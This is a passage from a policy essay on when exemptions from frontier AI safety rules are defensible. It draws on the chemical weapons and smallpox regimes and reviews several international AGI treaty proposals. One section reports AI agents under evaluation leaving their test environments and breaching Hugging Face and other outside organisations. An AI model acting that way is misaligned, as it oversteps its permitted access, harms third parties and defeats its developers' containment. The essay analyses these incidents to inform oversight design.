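The most serious argument for exceptions is that a mistake in uniform rules affects everyone who follows them. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made this argument about banking in a 2014 article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*. Under the Basel accords, regulators around the world used similar rules to decide how much capital banks needed. In her account, the rules encouraged banks everywhere to follow similar strategies, so one regulatory error contributed to a global crisis. If some countries had used different rules, fewer banks might have made the same mistake,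 and regulators could have compared how well each set of rules worked.

The same could happen with frontier AI. If every law required the same test for dangerous biological knowledge and the test missed one route to a pathogen, every developer's model could pass with the same flaw. But governments can impose the same duty and let developers choose how to meet it. The three American states already do this with their safety frameworks, which provides some of the diversity Romano wants, though developers may still copy one another.

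Her argument also supports a narrower exception than most zones would offer. She proposed letting countries depart from the Basel rules only after other regulators had reviewed the plan. Each departure would then be monitored, and could be ended if it increased the danger to the financial system as a whole. A developer using this argument would have to propose another way to find dangerous capabilities or protect its weights, not just ask to be excused from doing so.

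## When an exemption can be defended: designated sites, stricter controls and limits

Governments have long applied a stricter arrangement than Romano's supervised exceptions to chemical weapons and smallpox. They forbid a dangerous activity everywhere, then allow a little of it at a named site where the operator has more duties than anyone outside. A special economic zone usually does the opposite, since companies go there to have fewer duties.

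### One small plant for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows some peaceful uses of the chemicals in them. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. Armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, for example, and doctors have treated cancer with a chemical relative of mustard gas. The rules for such work are in the convention's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces.

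A country may make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in quantities that those purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Each country must do most of its production at one government-approved site, called a "single small-scale facility". The equipment there must not be set up for continuous production. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may total no more than 500 litres.

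Inspectors can measure a vessel even when they cannot tell what a government intends to do with a chemical. A country that wanted to make many tonnes quickly would need larger equipment, which is hard to hide from an inspector on site.

At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the country must send the international inspectorate its precise location, an inventory of its equipment and detailed diagrams. The two sides must also agree on inspection procedures before work starts. Each year the country reports what the facility made, used and stored, and forecasts the next year's production. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments they keep there. How often they visit depends on the risk.

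The annex relaxes these rules for smaller quantities. A country may approve one extra site to produce up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others to produce up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. A laboratory that produces less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs no declaration or inspection. A hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill many people, so the drafters accepted some danger to avoid inspecting every university chemistry department.

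The one-tonne limit applies to the whole country, so a government can't increase its allowance by opening more sites. The convention also restricts transfers. A country may send the chemicals only to another member, for the same purposes and normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. An AI exemption tied to one data centre would need similar rules for every copy of the model that left it.

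### Two laboratories for smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now keep the live virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, an international committee oversees all research with live virus, safety inspections of both sites, and distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

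According to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), the research must benefit public health, and any resulting vaccines, drugs or tests must be available to WHO's member states. People everywhere bear some risk from what is stored in the two freezers, so it is fair that they share the benefits. Few special zones offer comparable benefits to people outside them.

Inspections have not always been regular. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to each site roughly every two years, but none to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic may explain most of that gap, but the virus remained in storage throughout. A site whose safety depends on outside inspectors needs a rule for periods when they cannot come, such as stopping all but essential work.

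The arrangement has also lasted much longer than governments first intended. In 1999, WHO's member states agreed to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and WHO set up the committee to help carry out a resolution on destroying the stocks. The committee has since advised keeping them for research. Member states endorsed that advice in 2024 and plan another review by 2029. Each extension may have been sensible, but a temporary exception can last for decades if its supporters can keep finding useful experiments to do.

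Guarding the two sites in Atlanta and Siberia also does nothing to control smallpox virus that is kept or made elsewhere. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. The Scientist's *Researchers* reports that CDC scientist Inger Damon and two colleagues warned that year that synthetic biology had made it possible to recreate the virus.

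### Proposals for a designated AI developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made an early proposal to apply this design to AI. Their treaty would allow only one international institution to train advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on training computation. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. Governments would require cloud companies to refuse larger training runs.

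MAGIC's researchers would work in separate groups on computers isolated from the internet. They would undergo background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as existing ones, and would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Member states would share the benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise, at some cost to security. They leave open whether governments would agree to the plan. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cited MAGIC and drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention for a draft treaty against dangerous AI development.

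The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement with no such exempt facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations even at inspected sites. Almost every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Declaring a facility would bring inspectors but would not raise the limit. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval at the site from both American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these thresholds.

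They reject the assumption behind MAGIC that good supervision can make such training safe. In their view, nobody, including any international body that might run the site, knows how to give very advanced AI reliable goals. They would consider lifting the ban after years of progress on that problem, perhaps alongside a globally monitored development project.

Their draft would let an international technical body authorise runs above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. The open-ended last category is risky. If both countries wanted the same large model, neither would have much reason to veto it once the director-general called it safe.

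Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more permissive. Its draft treaty would set up an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran an early satellite network. The project would hire one or more companies to build AI as capable as people at nearly all economically useful work. A member country could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model only with the project's approval, and with checks that the model could not do much of the work of AI research.

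| Proposal | Limit on ordinary training | Who may exceed it | Who could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations (suggested) | One international institution | The institution itself |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | An international technical body |
| Forethought | 10²⁷ operations | An international project, and members it approves | Leaders of the founding countries, through shared kill switches |

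Forethought's project would spend heavily on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so it would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts this because a large lead would let the project pause when its models became dangerous. The plan depends on the project pausing once it has that lead, even though its investors would expect a return.

### Concentrated power, hidden chips and rival states

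All three proposals would give a few governments great power over AI, which Forethought counts among its main doubts about its own plan. To limit American control, the plan would put half of the project's computers in other founding countries. It would also divide the encrypted weights among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before the weights could be unlocked. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

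Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good answer to anyone who would leave the companies alone, but it is less convincing to those who would let several developers continue under strict national laws.

Verification is harder for AI than for chemicals because the same rack of chips can train a dangerous model or answer questions with an old one, and it looks the same from outside. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

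The allowance of 16 undeclared chips is based on how long they would take to train a model. Using low-precision arithmetic and optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, which is too slow to be practical. However, Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, it would have fallen by a factor of 27, and the 16 chips could match the ability of the banned 10²⁴-operation model in about 27 days.

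They would therefore also ban research into better training methods, a severe restriction they say they regret. The chemical convention's one-tonne limit does not weaken in this way, because a gram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997.

Countries might also break the agreement to get ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions.

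For example, suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and puts the loss from an uncontrollable model at 1,000. If its rival has stopped, racing alone is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, where *q* is the chance of losing control. This is negative when *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A government that put the risk at 20% would prefer to stop too, while one that put it at 1% would race.

A government has less reason to stop if its rival is still racing, because it then faces the danger either way. Each side therefore needs proof that the other has stopped, and a secret exempt site would destroy confidence in that proof. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still saw no political will to adopt their draft when they published it in conference proceedings in July.

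### Whether a site can contain the risk

A one-tonne limit works for nerve agents because they get used up, and half as much does roughly half the damage. A virus multiplies, so containing it matters more than limiting the quantity. The last person known to have died of smallpox, a photographer named Janet Parker, fell ill in 1978 after working in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Experts still disagree about how the virus reached her.

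Model weights can multiply too, since anyone with a copy can make more. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also do damage elsewhere even if its weights never leave the site, provided its computer has an outside connection.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached other outside systems, and OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three outside organisations during evaluations.

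These cases show that a test can have effects beyond the tester's premises. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's most experienced developers, and both had strong reasons to keep their agents contained. A zone that excused developers from safety duties because their models were "only under test" would rely on the kind of containment that failed at both companies within a few months.

The OpenAI case also shows the limits of letting a company supervise itself. Warnings came early enough to act on, but no outsider was responsible for stopping the work. OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their 91-page report did not cover most of the two months in which the behaviour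 developed.

None of this proves that a stricter site would fail, because the test environments were not isolated facilities of the kind that Hausenloy and colleagues describe. It would be much harder for a model to affect anyone else from computers with no outside connection. But customers couldn't reach the model either, and a developer that has spent billions on it will want to sell access. Even MAGIC would eventually share its results. Isolation can reduce the danger during research, but the developer still has to find out what the model can do before releasing it.

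### Conditions for a defensible exemption

The chemical and smallpox rules suggest what an acceptable exemption would need. The sandboxes and zones that governments have tried or proposed provide examples of success and failure.

An exemption should first replace the protection it removes with an equivalent one, because the people at risk need that protection regardless of which rule provides it. California's law does this by accepting incident reports made under federal rules at least as strict as its own. OpenAI's 2025 proposal offered no equivalent protection because it set no minimum tests.

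Any harm should also be limited and mostly reversible. A trial is useful because officials can learn from mistakes, but they cannot correct a mistake that has killed thousands. Utah's prescription pilot largely meets this standard. A bad renewal could kill a patient, but it affects one person, lasts no more than 90 days, and a doctor can usually cancel it. Nobody can recall a stolen model, so Trump's order on data centres failed this standard when it dropped the lease conditions on guarding model weights.

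An exemption decision should name both the rule being waived and the participant. Otherwise officials cannot work out what protection they are removing or whether the applicant can manage without it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic names both. Texas lets officials waive "certain laws and regulations" without listing them, so the scope of each exemption depends on how carefully they write the approval.

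A cap on scale limits the harm an unexpected fault can do while officials are still learning about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets such a cap in tonnes and litres, but Arizona set none for Uber's self-driving cars.

Someone with no stake in the trial's success should monitor it and have the power to stop it as soon as danger appears. European sandbox authorities can suspend a dangerous test, whereas the SANDBOX Act would not let the White House revoke the waiver of a company that kept to its agreement.

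An exemption should take effect only after an official has examined the risks and approved it. The SANDBOX Act does not meet this standard because an agency's failure to respond could count as having no objection. Texas's sandbox does, since the relevant regulators must approve each test.

Participants should remain liable for the damage they cause. Liability gives them a reason to be careful when a rule no longer applies to them, and it spares injured people the cost of someone else's experiment. The EU's sandboxes keep participants liable, but the draft Great American AI Act would shield auditors from some claims.

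An exemption also needs an end date, because a model that was harmless to exempt this year may have a far more capable successor next year. Doctronic's agreement can last at most two years, whereas Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors at least 50. A date alone may achieve little, as the smallpox stocks show, so anyone seeking an extension should have to make the full case again.

Finally, the government should publish the results, including failures, so that outsiders can check its conclusions and other regulators can learn from what happened. It can leave out details that would help an attacker. WHO publishes its smallpox committee's reports, while in the EU even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read a sandbox exit report.

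A request for an exemption should not go ahead if it could lead to an irreversible catastrophe or if no equivalent safeguard exists, however well it meets the other conditions. Better drafting cannot fix either problem, though it can add a missing end date, written decision or promise to publish.

### Two requests from Tamarack

Suppose Congress has passed a law on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department requires large developers to file their quarterly summaries of internal risks twice. Tamarack, one such developer, uploads each summary to the department's secure portal, then copies it onto a separate form for CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, which already has access to the portal. Tamarack asks to skip the second form for a year.

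Its bolder request is to release its next model from a compute zone without first assessing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. For six months, it would limit access to 10,000 customers, keep the weights on its own computers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it found any.

| Condition | Skipping the second form | Skipping the risk assessment |
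|---|---|---|
| Equivalent protection | CAISI reads the first filing | Monitoring begins only after release |
| Bounded, reversible harm | Tamarack can send a missing form the same day | One attack could kill thousands |
| Named rule and participant | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on scale | Four filings | 10,000 customers, though one could be enough |
| Independent monitoring with power to stop | CAISI can demand the form at any time | A regulator could stop the release but would know little about the danger |
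| No approval by silence | Written approval | Written approval |
| Continuing liability | Penalties for false filings remain | Damages could exceed Tamarack's assets |
| Expiry | One year | Six months, but the harm could be permanent |
| Published results | A note on any late or missing information | A report, though a clean record would prove little |

Commerce should probably grant the first request, after checking that the two forms are duplicates. If only the CAISI form includes a phone number for someone who can shut the model down at night, skipping it would remove a small protection, but Tamarack could add the number to its portal filing. If the year goes well, Commerce should drop the second form for every developer, since Tamarack's rivals have the same duplicate work.

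The second request has some merit because the cap on customers reduces the danger. Suppose one customer in a million would use the model for an attack. The chance that a group of 10,000 contains at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. With 100 million customers, it would be almost certain. But the cap would not make an attack any less severe, and Tamarack could not take back advice that the attacker had already received. Its staff would also be monitoring for misuse without first finding out which dangerous tasks the model could help with.

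Tamarack might argue that delay could also harm people, for instance if the model could speed up work on a vaccine during an outbreak. The government could then let a national laboratory use the model on isolated computers, under supervision, while testers finished the assessment. Patients could still benefit from the research, and the model would not be available to 10,000 strangers in the meantime.

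If Tamarack's real complaint is that the required test is slow or out of date, it could ask to use a different one. An independent laboratory would run both tests on the next model before release, and Commerce would compare the results. If the new test missed a dangerous ability that the old one caught, Tamarack would have to fix the problem before selling the model, and would go back to the old test for the model after that.
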